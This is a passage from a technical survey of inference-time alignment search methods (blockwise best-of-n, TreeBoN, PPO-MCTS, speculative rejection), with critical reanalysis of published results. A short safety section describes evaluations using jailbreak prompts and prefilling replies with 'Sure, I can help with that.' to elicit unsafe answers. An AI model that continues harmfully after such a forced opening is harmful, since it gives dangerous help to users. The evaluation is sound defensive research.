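At the end, the search returns the highest-scoring response. With W = 1, this is blockwise best-of-n. The small models can use a different vocabulary from the large model, because the program can convert the text from one set of tokens to the other. The method also doesn't need the large model's probabilities, so it works through an API that returns only text.

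If the tuned model optimally trades off reward against KL divergence from the untuned one, the score ranks prefixes by value. The value of a prefix is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the small untuned model's completions. Each token's log-ratio is proportional to the change in value that the token brings, so the sum of the log-ratios is proportional to the value of the prefix minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every candidate. However, real tuned models only approximate the optimal trade-off, and the large model may continue the same prefix quite differently from the small one.

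Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters as guides and compared ways of splitting a budget of 16 between prefixes and continuations per prefix. One prefix with 16 continuations worked best for continuing film reviews in a positive tone, while eight prefixes with two continuations each worked best for summarising Reddit posts. They suggest that the extra prefixes help the search avoid local optima, and that partial scores are more reliable for sentiment than for summaries. Both explanations are plausible, since a cheerful phrase usually stays cheerful as the review continues, while the value of a summary's first clause depends on what the rest covers.

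They also tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions. The guides were two 7-billion-parameter pairs, Zephyr and Tulu. GPT-4-turbo compared each response with one of its own, and the win rates are adjusted for length. Best-of-n used the same log-ratio score and the same number of samples, 16 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 for the others.

| Base model | No search | Zephyr: best-of-n | Zephyr: beam search | Tulu: best-of-n | Tulu: beam search |
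|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

Beam search won all ten comparisons with best-of-n, by an average of 1.7 points. Most of the individual gaps could be chance, since a win rate near 25% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 points, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten wins. The experiment doesn't include best-of-n with an ordinary reward model, which is what most developers would use.

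Zephyr, the guide, wins 13.2% of comparisons by itself, so it is far weaker than Llama-3-70B. The most interesting result here is that it still improves Llama-3-70B. The search is not worthwhile for Llama-2-7B-chat, because it generates 16 times as much text to reach 13.7%, about the same as Zephyr alone.

### Ranking B² candidates with a value function

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search with a trained value function. The search extends each of B prefixes with B sampled blocks, ranks the B² results by value and keeps the best B. A beam of four therefore generates 16 tokens for each token of the response, and a beam of eight generates 64.

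Their main contribution is the way they train the value function. A value function trained only on the base model's ordinary responses has seen few of the unusually good prefixes that a search produces. They therefore train in rounds:

1. They sample four responses to each prompt from the base model.
2. They train the value function on these responses in the same way as CD-FUDGE.
3. They sample new responses with the value function guiding the base model, then train on those.

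The second round also changes what the value function predicts to the reward of a response whose remaining text will be guided too, which is closer to what happens during the search.

The experiments used the same search with different prefix scores, so they are useful for comparing the scores. The figures are average rewards on 300 prompts per task.

| Prefix score | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
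| Ordinary reward model | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Value function trained on base-model responses (FUDGE) | 4.05 | About 2.7 |
| Four responses per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Four responses per prompt, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

On summaries, the base model scored 3.2 without search, so the ordinary reward model achieved about a third of the best method's gain. Training on guided responses helped dialogue much more than summaries, and a third round raised the dialogue reward only to 3.15. The main experiments compare value functions with each other and leave out best-of-n, so they don't show whether the beam was worth the computation.

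### TreeBoN, layer by layer

TreeBoN, the method of Qiu and colleagues, keeps many more prefixes. With 128 initial candidates, four layers, four children per prefix and a limit of 384 tokens, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes 128 openings of 96 tokens.
2. The program scores them and keeps the best 32.
3. The base model writes four continuations of 96 tokens for each survivor, which makes 128 candidates again.
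4. The program repeats the selection and branching at 192 and 288 tokens.
5. An ordinary reward model scores the 128 complete responses and picks one.

The base model generates up to 128 × 384 = 49,152 tokens, the same as in best-of-128, but three quarters of the text after the first layer is in continuations that best-of-128 would never have sampled.

The score for pruning is a weighted version of the log-ratio,

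Σₖ (1/k) · log [p_tuned(yₖ | text so far) / p_untuned(yₖ | text so far)],

where k is the token's position in the response. The first token has a weight of 1 and the 96th about 0.01. This makes the opening dominate. If the log-ratios of all tokens were independent and equally variable, the first ten tokens would account for about 95% of the variance in the score at the first cut. At the third cut, the newest 96 tokens would account for about 0.1%.

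The later cuts would then mostly repeat the ranking of the first. In the extreme case, the program keeps all four children of the best eight parents each time, so the 32 prefixes that survive the third cut come from only two of the original openings. With random selection, they would come from about 17.

Qiu and colleagues publish an example of the narrowing, in which the prompt asks whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. They print continuations of four second-layer fragments, which come from only two openings. One opening correctly explains that unicorns are mythical, while the other accepts the false premise and explains why people could catch them. A second correct opening scored well in the first layer, but none of the printed continuations come from it.

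Qiu and colleagues tried several other weightings at 384 tokens. Dividing the plain log-ratio by the length gave a win rate of 59.1% over best-of-128, and a weight that shrinks by 5% with every token gave 57.0%. The second score gives almost no weight to anything after the first 96 tokens, yet its win rate is only 5 points below that of the proposed score, a gap that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a good opening once.

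### Results, and what produced them

The main experiments used two guides, one from the RLHFlow project and one from Salesforce, both tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also served as the base. GPT-4 compared TreeBoN with best-of-128, in which an ordinary reward model picked the response. Each cell gives the win rate with the RLHFlow guide, then with the Salesforce guide.

| Dataset | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 768 tokens |
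|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 63.6, 63.7 | 62.2, 62.5 | 51.3, 58.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 61.9, 63.1 | 53.9, 62.8 | 51.9, 57.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 60.9, 60.7 | 56.7, 59.7 | 48.7, 54.7 |
| TutorEval | 62.7, 65.0 | 53.7, 65.1 | 46.6, 55.9 |

At 768 tokens the advantage is gone with the RLHFlow guide and about halved with the Salesforce one. Each figure comes from three runs on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which understates the uncertainty because the runs reuse the same prompts. Unlike the win rates of Zhou and colleagues, these are not corrected for length, and GPT-4 judges tend to prefer longer answers.

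These samples are too small to show which tree shape works best. At 384 tokens, the win rate was 58.5% with three layers, 62.2% with four and 62.5% with five. It was 60.4% with two children per prefix and 62.2% with four. Qiu and colleagues conclude that more layers consistently help, but chance could explain all of these differences.

It could also explain the paper's most striking claim, that TreeBoN still wins 55% of comparisons with 6.3% of the compute. In that test, a tree with eight initial candidates won 54.5% of comparisons against best-of-128, about one and a half standard errors above an even result. The same tree won 56.4% against best-of-8. Its win rate was only about two points lower against a baseline with 16 times as many samples, so GPT-4 apparently rated best-of-8 and best-of-128 about the same. The 55% result may therefore reflect wasted samples in the baseline more than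 the strength of the tree.

Qiu and colleagues also compared TreeBoN with CARDS and with speculative rejection, which prunes without branching. The comparison used about 3,000 tokens per prompt for the shorter limit and 6,000 for the longer one, with best-of-16 as the baseline for all three methods.

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative rejection | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| CARDS | 51.0% | 49.7% |
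| TreeBoN | 63.2% | 55.2% |

This comparison isn't fair to CARDS, which used settings that its authors chose for Llama-7B and a different reward model. Its acceptance threshold depends on the reward model's scale, so it needed tuning again. More importantly, TreeBoN was the only one of the three with a tuned guide. An ablation on AlpacaFarm separates the guide from the tree:

| Search and score | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
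|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-128, RLHFlow guide | 58.5% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Tree, RLHFlow guide | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |
| Best-of-128, Salesforce guide | 60.1% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 54.9% |
| Tree, Salesforce guide | 63.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

The guide brings much of the gain even without the tree, which barely beats best-of-128 on its own. With the Salesforce guide, adding the tree raises the win rate by 2 to 6 points, but with the RLHFlow guide it makes a clear difference only at 384 tokens.

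Even that may overstate the value of branching. In the tree search, the guide prunes and the reward model picks the final response, so the response has to score well on both. In the best-of-128 rows, the guide alone picks the response. A better control would sample 128 complete responses, keep the 32 that the guide rates highest and use the reward model to pick one of them. Qiu and colleagues didn't run this control. Their compute count also leaves out the reward model's scoring of the 128 final responses.

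The guide is itself an aligned language model of the same size as the base, so a developer who has it could use it to answer the prompt with less than a hundredth of the computation. Qiu and colleagues never compare TreeBoN with plain sampling from the guide, or with best-of-n on its samples. Their only comparison with the guide's own output uses a 128-wide beam search for its most probable text, which a tree of 64 candidates beat 55% of the time at 192 tokens and 58% at 384. This is a weak baseline, since Zhou and colleagues found that this kind of beam search doesn't consistently improve on sampling.

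Results on GSM8K, a mathematics test, suggest that the guide is strong on its own. TreeBoN with the RLHFlow guide solved 65% of the problems at 384 tokens. In a separate experiment, the guide apparently wrote the solutions itself, and best-of-128 solved 97%. A specialised process reward model chose the answers in that experiment, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to test the guide alone first. In that experiment, branching also raised accuracy from 44% to 51% when solutions had to fit in 192 tokens, but it didn't help at 384.

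### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search can't return to a prefix it has discarded, but Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can revisit a neglected branch while it decides on the next move. MCTS helped the AlphaGo programs reach superhuman strength at Go. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) applies MCTS to text one token at a time.

Their value function costs nothing extra to train. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, trains a value model alongside the language model, and developers usually throw it away afterwards. PPO-MCTS keeps it. For each token, the program runs S simulations, and each simulation has four stages:

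1. Selection: starting from the current prefix, the program moves down the tree until it reaches a prefix it has not yet explored. At each step it takes the token with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus.
2. Expansion: it runs the language model on that prefix and adds the k most likely next tokens to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it runs the value model on the prefix, or uses the actual reward if the text is complete.
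4. Backup: it updates the visit counts and average values of all the prefixes on the path back to the start.

The sum in the selection stage is

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the estimated value of taking the token, p its probability under the language model, N the number of visits to the current prefix, n the number of visits to the prefix with the token added, and c a constant.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The PPO model's most likely next word is "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. With invented numbers, c = 1 and nine visits to the prompt, the next simulation might look like this:

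| Next word | Probability | Visits | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.5 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| "person" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "more" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | **0.90** |

The program tries "more" because it has not tried it before. If the value model returns 0.1, the sum for "more" falls to 0.42, and the next simulation goes to "person". After the last simulation, the program chooses the next token according to the visit counts, which favors tokens that scored well repeatedly.

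An untried token starts with its parent's value, which is 0.3 here. Standard MCTS starts it at zero. But PPO values can be in the tens, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues found that starting at zero suppressed exploration so severely that the search behaved like greedy decoding.

| Task | PPO model alone | Best-of-n | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Negative continuation | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
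| Highest toxicity in 25 samples | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Question answering with generated knowledge | 58.7% | Not tested | 59.1% |
| Chatbot reward | 1.72 | Not tested | 1.75 |

The gains are large for sentiment and toxicity but small for the helpful and harmless chatbot, the task closest to ordinary alignment. Human raters also preferred the search's positive continuations, by 49% to 27%, but found the PPO model's text more on topic.

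The best-of-n figures for sentiment can't be a fair measure of the method. About half of the PPO model's samples were positive, so 50 samples should nearly always include a positive one, yet best-of-50 did no better than a single sample. The likely reason is that Liu, Cohen and colleagues used the value model to choose among the samples, even though the actual reward was available for complete texts and PPO-MCTS could use it. Best-of-50 might well have matched PPO-MCTS if they had chosen by the reward instead.

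Better evidence for the tree comes from using the value model without it. When the program scored the most likely next tokens once with the value model and sampled from the result, the chatbot's reward fell to 0.89, from 1.72 without guidance. The settings differed somewhat, but the result suggests that averaging values over many simulations makes an unreliable value model usable. Replacing the value model with the reward model inside the tree gave 1.70, so the tree needed a score trained on prefixes.

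Each simulation runs the language model and the value model once, so generating a token takes about 2S model runs. With S = 50, a 128-token reply takes about 12,800 runs, compared with 128 for ordinary decoding. Reusing the part of the tree below the chosen token saves some of this work. But each simulation for a token depends on the results of earlier ones, so a GPU can't easily run them all at once, as it can with the samples in best-of-n.

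### Do trees beat best-of-n on safety?

*Saffron-1* (2025) argues that ordinary tree search is a poor fit for safety because it calls a process reward model so often. Choosing among K possible next tokens typically takes K calls, so more exploration makes the search less efficient. The paper proposes a "multifurcation reward model", which scores the possible next tokens together and so needs far fewer calls. This model can replace the process reward model in any tree search.

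In the safety test of *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, value-guided beam search raised the share of safe responses to jailbreak prompts from 92.9% to as much as 97.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 65.3% to 86.2% for an uncensored version of the model. The 4,800 training prompts and 200 test prompts came from the same collection of attacks, so the result is weak evidence for how the method handles new kinds of attack. The test also had no best-of-n baseline.

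Lin and Zhang (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. They began each reply to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that." and measured how often the model then gave an unsafe answer. Their chunk-level beam search kept six prefixes, sampled six 30-token chunks from each and ranked them with an ordinary reward model. They measured helpfulness as the average score out of 10 that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to replies to 150 HH-RLHF prompts.

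| Model and measure | No search | Best-of-64 | Beam search | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe | 54.0% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsafe | 67.8% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe | 25.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.39 | 8.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 7.66 | 8.11 | 7.91 | 7.71 |

Beam search beat best-of-64 only on the 3B model's safety, by 2.4 points. The two methods were level on safety on the larger Llama model, and best-of-64 was more helpful on both models. The Qwen row covers only 100 prompts, so its gap of four responses could be due to chance.

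Beam search generated less text than best-of-64, 36 tokens for each one it kept compared with 64. But it was slower, taking 327 minutes for 100 HH-RLHF prompts, while best-of-64 took 201. DARWIN is a tree search that keeps eight candidates and periodically replaces the weak ones with continuations of the best three. On the first 100 harmful prompts, 45% of its replies were unsafe. Lin and Zhang give no best-of-64 figure for those 100, but its rate on the full set was 34.3%, which suggests that DARWIN did worse, though with far fewer candidates.

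Their own method cut the 8B model's rate of unsafe replies to 26.2%. It uses the reward model's gradients to insert tokens that the base model might not have sampled, then lets the base model continue. This suggests that the searches lacked good candidates. Once a reply has begun by agreeing to help, the base model may rarely generate a refusal, however often the search branches.

### Setting the number of prefixes

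On this evidence, one prefix is a reasonable default when the score is reliable early, and a beam is worth testing when it isn't. A developer can run the test at a fixed budget:

1. Hold the number of candidates per step at 16 and compare one prefix with 16 continuations, four with four and eight with two. Use the same score and the same final selector throughout.
2. Record how many different openings remain after each cut. If a beam soon descends from a single opening, limit the number of survivors per parent or go back to one prefix and save the memory.
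3. Include best-of-16 with the same final selector. If a guide does the pruning, let it first filter the complete responses in this baseline too.
4. If the guide is a language model that can answer prompts, include its own samples and best-of-n on them.

A beam that narrows over time, as in AdaBeam, is another option when the first cut is the least reliable.

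## Stopping weak candidates early: speculative rejection

Speculative rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, also narrows a set of candidates as the text grows, but unlike TreeBoN it never branches. It starts far more responses than one GPU could finish, stops the weakest whenever memory runs short, and returns the best response that finishes. It differs from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them to generate a single response faster.

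### Idle memory at the start of best-of-n

For every token, each of a language model's attention layers computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers it reuses for all later tokens. The program stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows by the same amount with every token of every response, about 131 kilobytes for Llama-3-8B at 16-bit precision.

Suppose a GPU has 31 gigabytes free after loading the models. The cache can then hold about 240,000 tokens, enough for 120 responses of 2,000 tokens each. If responses may reach that length, best-of-n on this GPU is limited to n = 120. But when each response is only 100 tokens long, the 120 responses fill 5% of the cache, which could hold 2,400 responses of that length.

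With a small batch, much of the GPU's computing capacity is also idle, because the GPU spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. It reads them once per step however many responses it is extending, so extra responses add little time until the batch is large.

### The algorithm

For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. It picks a starting batch size from the free memory and the length of the prompt. The batch can contain thousands of responses.
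2. It extends all the responses until memory is nearly full.
3. The reward model scores each fragment.
4. The program computes a cutoff, the α-quantile of the scores, and stops every response that scores below it. This frees their memory.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the surviving responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest reward.

The rejection rate α is the fraction of responses the program stops at each cut. In an example with invented scores, a user asks how to stop a smoke alarm from beeping, and eight candidate responses fill the memory.

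| Fragment | Score |
|---|---|
| "Take the battery out and leave it out" | −1.9 |
| "Tape over the sensor, which should" | −0.4 |
| "There are many possible reasons for this, so" | 0.3 |
| "That noise can be maddening, especially at" | 0.8 |
| "It depends on the model, so check" | 1.5 |
| "A regular chirp usually means that the" | 2.1 |
| "Press the test button, and if it" | 2.6 |
| "Replace the battery first, because a low" | 3.0 |

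With α = 0.5, the cutoff is 1.15, halfway between the fourth and fifth scores, and the program stops the first four responses. With α = 0.25, the usual interpolation between scores gives a cutoff of 0.125, and the program stops two. With α = 0.75, the cutoff is 2.225, and it stops all but the last two.

A quantile cutoff adjusts to the prompt's general level of reward, whereas a fixed cutoff of 1.15 might keep every response to an easy prompt and none to a hard one. But a quantile cutoff also removes the same share of candidates regardless of how good they are or how much their scores differ.

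Sun and colleagues include newly finished responses when they compute the cutoff. If those score well, the program stops only unfinished responses. Finished responses need no further generation, so it seems better to set them aside and rank only the unfinished ones.

### Raising or lowering the rejection rate

After a cut, the remaining responses can grow to 1/(1−α) times their length at the cut before they fill the memory again. With α = 0.5 and 2,400 starting responses, the cuts in the example come at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens.

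The table compares three rejection rates, assuming every surviving response runs to 2,000 tokens. The last two columns give the chance that the response with the highest final reward survives the first cut, if scores are normally distributed and the correlation between partial and final scores is 0.5 or 0.1.

| α | Left after the first cut | Cuts | Responses finished | Fragments scored | Best survives, correlation 0.5 | Best survives, correlation 0.1 |
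|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,920 | 14 | 106 | About 11,500 | Over 99% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 5 | 75 | 4,650 | 98% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 240 | 2 | 24 | 2,640 | 70% | 17% |

A low rejection rate α removes candidates gradually, so most are judged on more text. A high rate removes most candidates at the first cut and then leaves 90% of the memory empty again. Sun and colleagues found that a lower α gave higher final rewards but took slightly longer, because the reward model scored more fragments and the batches stayed larger.

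The starting batch size matters as much as α. Starting with 1,200 responses instead of 2,400 delays the first cut from 100 tokens to 200. When early scores are unreliable, this works better than lowering α, because even a low α removes good candidates if the ranking is close to random. An α of 0.5, which Sun and colleagues used for their win-rate test, is a reasonable starting point.

### Results on AlpacaFarm

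Sun and colleagues ran speculative rejection on one H100 GPU with 100 AlpacaFarm prompts. The largest best-of-n batch one GPU could finish was 120, so they used best-of-120 as the baseline and doubled n up to 3,840, which needs 32 GPUs to run at the same speed. With Llama-3-8B and a Mistral-7B reward model, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one. The figure varied between models, but the trend was the same.

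They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses with those from best-of-120. For this comparison, they used a different reward model, ArmoRM, to guide the selection. Each cell gives the win rate, then the length-adjusted win rate.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-240 | 60.7, 60.1 | 50.5, 50.3 | 49.9, 52.9 |
| Best-of-480 | 61.3, 61.8 | 58.9, 59.9 | 50.5, 53.1 |
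| Best-of-960 | 67.5, 68.1 | 59.2, 60.3 | 50.4, 51.6 |
| Best-of-1,920 | 75.2, 76.3 | 60.6, 61.1 | 51.9, 53.1 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1, 77.2 | 59.2, 57.9 | 53.4, 54.0 |
| Speculative rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4, 73.3 | 73.6, 77.9 | 55.5, 58.8 |

On Mistral-7B, speculative rejection falls between best-of-960 and best-of-1,920, roughly as expected from a version of best-of-n that uses less compute. Its large lead on Llama-3-8B is harder to explain. Stopping candidates early can only lose high-scoring responses, and extra samples can't explain the lead, because doubling n from 1,920 to 3,840 brought no improvement. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance may explain part of the lead. Requiring surviving responses to score well at several lengths may also help, perhaps by filtering out text that exploits the reward model only when complete.

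The table also shows that much of the extra reward from very large n did not make the answers better in GPT-4-Turbo's judgment. By the reward model's scores, best-of-3,840 should beat best-of-120 about 97% of the time, because the best of all 3,960 responses is nearly always in the larger set. GPT-4-Turbo preferred best-of-3,840 only 76%, 59% and 53% of the time.

The gain was smallest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model. Sun and colleagues explain that it is already better aligned and writes shorter responses, so there are fewer rejection rounds. In the memory example, replies that end by token 300 go through only the cuts at 100 and 200 tokens. The GPU could also finish 800 replies of that length at once, so a best-of-n baseline limited to 120 would leave memory unused even at the end. This model also had little to gain from more samples, since its win rate barely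 rose with n. Most chat models are instruction-tuned, so the Llama-3-8B-Instruct column is the best guide to the gain developers should expect with short replies.

### How much of the speedup comes from the method

Sun and colleagues wrote their own inference engine for speculative rejection. It calculates how many tokens will fit in memory and reserves that memory in advance. For best-of-n they used the standard generation routine in HuggingFace's transformers library, and they acknowledge that its efficiency varies between models. The comparison therefore reflects differences in the software as well as in the methods.

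Another of their experiments shows how large this effect can be. They replaced the reward model with the average log-probability of the response's tokens and measured total GPU time. On Mistral-7B, speculative rejection took 43% as long as best-of-120, although it started with a much larger batch and kept the memory fuller. They attribute the shorter time partly to an inefficient implementation of one kind of attention in the HuggingFace library. On Llama-3-8B the two methods took about the same time, and on the instruction-tuned version speculative rejection took 2.4 times as long.

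The reward result depends less on the engine, because best-of-n needed between 1,920 and 3,840 samples to match the reward that speculative rejection reached, however fast the code generated them. But converting those sample counts into 16 to 32 GPUs assumes that one GPU can finish only 120 responses, and an engine that manages memory better might fit more.

The saving also depends on the memory being otherwise idle. A busy service fills it with other users' requests, which a batch of thousands of responses to one prompt would displace. Speculative rejection makes most sense when a developer has a GPU to spare for each prompt or is generating training data offline.

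Speculative rejection may not help with a small budget. In the comparison with TreeBoN, it only matched best-of-16, because a batch of that size finishes without filling the memory.

### Responses that start badly and end well

In the smoke-alarm example, the program stops the response beginning "There are many possible reasons for this, so" at α = 0.5. That response might have gone on to list every cause and its remedy and earned the highest reward. The program can't return to a response after stopping it, even if only the opening scored badly. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main weakness of speculative rejection.

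In mathematics, a low early score is often a good reason to stop generating a solution. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) found that solutions with a low reward at the first step rarely reached its acceptance threshold later. Liao and colleagues generated the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions and completed only the 16 that scored best. This maintained accuracy with less than 30% of the original token budget, but scores were less reliable when based on fewer tokens.

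Cheshmi and colleagues' search scores each reasoning step after 32, 64 or 128 tokens, keeps a quarter of the candidates and branches from those. They report that this early rejection cuts computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without reducing accuracy, but their full results include clear losses in accuracy when the search rejects candidates after fewer tokens. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

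| Model and number of candidates | Score at the end of the step | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 46.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 51.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.1% |

Waiting longer before stopping weak candidates helped in every row of the table, but not in every experiment. With a smaller scorer on SAT mathematics questions, Llama usually did worst when weak candidates were stopped at 128 tokens.

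Cheshmi and colleagues also prove that the chance of losing the best candidate is at most (N−1) · exp(−Δ²/4σ²), where N is the number of candidates, σ measures the noise in the scores, and Δ is the gap in expected partial score between the eventual winner and its closest rival. The proof assumes that the eventual winner already has the highest expected partial score, so it doesn't cover a winner that starts badly and ends well. Even under this assumption, with 64 candidates, the bound is below 100% only if the gap is more than four times the noise. Cheshmi and colleagues warn that early rejection may fail in creative writing, or in programming that involves backtracking, where quality can appear late.

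A developer can measure the problem by letting some rejected responses finish:

1. Save the text of a few stopped responses per prompt, chosen at random from all the cuts. Complete them later, when the GPU is free.
2. Score them with the final reward model and count how many beat the response that the program returned for the same prompt.
3. Multiply that rate by the number of responses stopped per prompt.
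4. Have people or an independent model compare the returned response with any that beat it.

The third step matters because even a tiny rate can add up when the program stops many responses. Suppose the developer completes 20 stopped responses for each of 200 prompts, and 4 of the 4,000 beat the returned response. That rate is only 0.1%, but if the program stops 2,325 responses per prompt, as in the example with α = 0.5, it loses about two per prompt that were better than the one it returned. The fourth step shows whether this loss matters. Among 2,400 normally distributed scores, the best is on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the second best, so losing it may not be noticeable. If most of the losses come from the first cut, the developer can start with a smaller batch. If they come from one type of prompt, ordinary best-of-n may be safer for those prompts.

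### Successors that adapt to the prompt

Sun and colleagues expected the correlation between partial and final rewards to vary between prompts, and left a prompt-dependent rejection rate to future work. Later methods mostly adapt the timing of rejection or the number of samples instead.

The closest successor is STEP, a method for reasoning models introduced in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). When memory is full, STEP stops only the lowest-scoring solution, so it needs no α and never removes more solutions than it has to. A small network scores each reasoning step from the language model's internal activations, and STEP ranks solutions by their average score so far. It then chooses the answer by a weighted vote among the surviving solutions.

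Liang and colleagues ran all the methods on the same modified version of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, so their timings are more convincing than those for speculative rejection. The table compares STEP with an ordinary majority vote among 64 solutions and with DeepConf, which stops solutions when the model's confidence is low.

| Model and test | Majority vote | DeepConf | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
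| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 mathematics | 86.7%, 1,430 s | 90.0%, 933 s | 88.3%, 675 s |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT mathematics | 62.9%, 2,891 s | 64.2%, 1,666 s | 66.3%, 1,061 s |
| Phi-4-14B, GPQA science | 76.3%, 1,081 s | 74.8%, 1,285 s | 76.7%, 445 s |
| Qwen3-4B, DivLogicEval logic | 54.3%, 228 s | 53.8%, 296 s | 55.7%, 209 s |

On AIME, STEP generated about a third more tokens than DeepConf but finished sooner. When the cache is full, vLLM normally suspends some solutions and later rebuilds their caches. In one test, this waiting took about 40% of the total time. STEP avoids this wait by stopping a solution when the cache fills. DeepConf is also slowed down because it has to finish 16 solutions before it starts the rest. Liang and colleagues report an average saving of 45% to 70%, mainly from long solutions. On the logic test, where solutions are shorter, STEP saved only 8%. STEP's scorer and vote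 both depend on problems with definite answers, so the method doesn't transfer directly to harmlessness.

*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the samples themselves to set the cutoff point. The program waits until no two responses are identical, generates 20 more tokens, and keeps only the response whose internal activations are most typical of the group. This needs no reward model. When every method used the same HuggingFace routine, it took nearly 50% less time than full best-of-n. The reported memory saving of over 90% is somewhat overstated for large n, because the formula used to calculate it leaves out the 20 extra tokens. The more serious problem for alignment is that the most typical response isn't necessarily a good one. If most of the samples are unsafe, the method will probably keep an unsafe one.

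Other methods vary the number of responses sampled for each prompt. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model to recognise whether a response is good enough, as well as which of two is better. Their program samples in small batches and stops when a response passes. When tuned for reliability, it let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses. When tuned instead for speed, it generated positive film reviews over 22% faster. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) groups the responses by answer, weights each group by reward, and stops sampling when a statistical test indicates that the weights have settled.

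Pu and colleagues keep the top half of the candidates, stop the bottom 30%, and rewrite the weak endings of those in between. They report better results than speculative rejection at small budgets, including on AlpacaEval. Their claim of 1.28 to 1.36 times fewer samples is less informative, because they count any candidate in the top half as acceptable. With those thresholds, even if every rewrite succeeds, the formula gives about 1 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.4 for a large batch, regardless of response quality.

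*SDR* (2026) still uses the fixed fraction for radiology reports, dropping the lowest-scoring candidates after each sentence until one remains. None of these methods adjusts α to the prompt for open-ended replies scored by an ordinary reward model. A simple way to do this would be to measure how much the fragment scores differ. If they are nearly equal, the ranking is mostly noise, and the program should remove only as many responses as it needs to continue.

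## Recovering from a wrong early choice

Blockwise search and speculative rejection can't reverse their choices, so a mistake restricts everything that follows. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", using a decoder that rejected any token containing that letter. The decoder wrote that Vicky "wants to buy two hamburgars". After writing "hamburg", it couldn't add the correct ending, "ers", because that contains an "e".

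Mistakes by a learned scorer are harder to notice. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" In this invented example, the base model proposes two equally likely openings, each with two equally likely endings.

| Opening | Score | Final reward, by ending | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, most people can, and" | 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "Ask a pharmacist first, because" | 0.4 | 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.6 |

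Blockwise search picks the first opening because it scores 0.1 higher. The search can then get a reward of at most 0.4, even if it ranks the endings perfectly. Both endings to the other opening have higher rewards.

If each choice has an independent 3% chance of ruining the response, 11% of responses fail after 4 choices, 39% after 16 and 86% after 64.

### How small scoring errors add up

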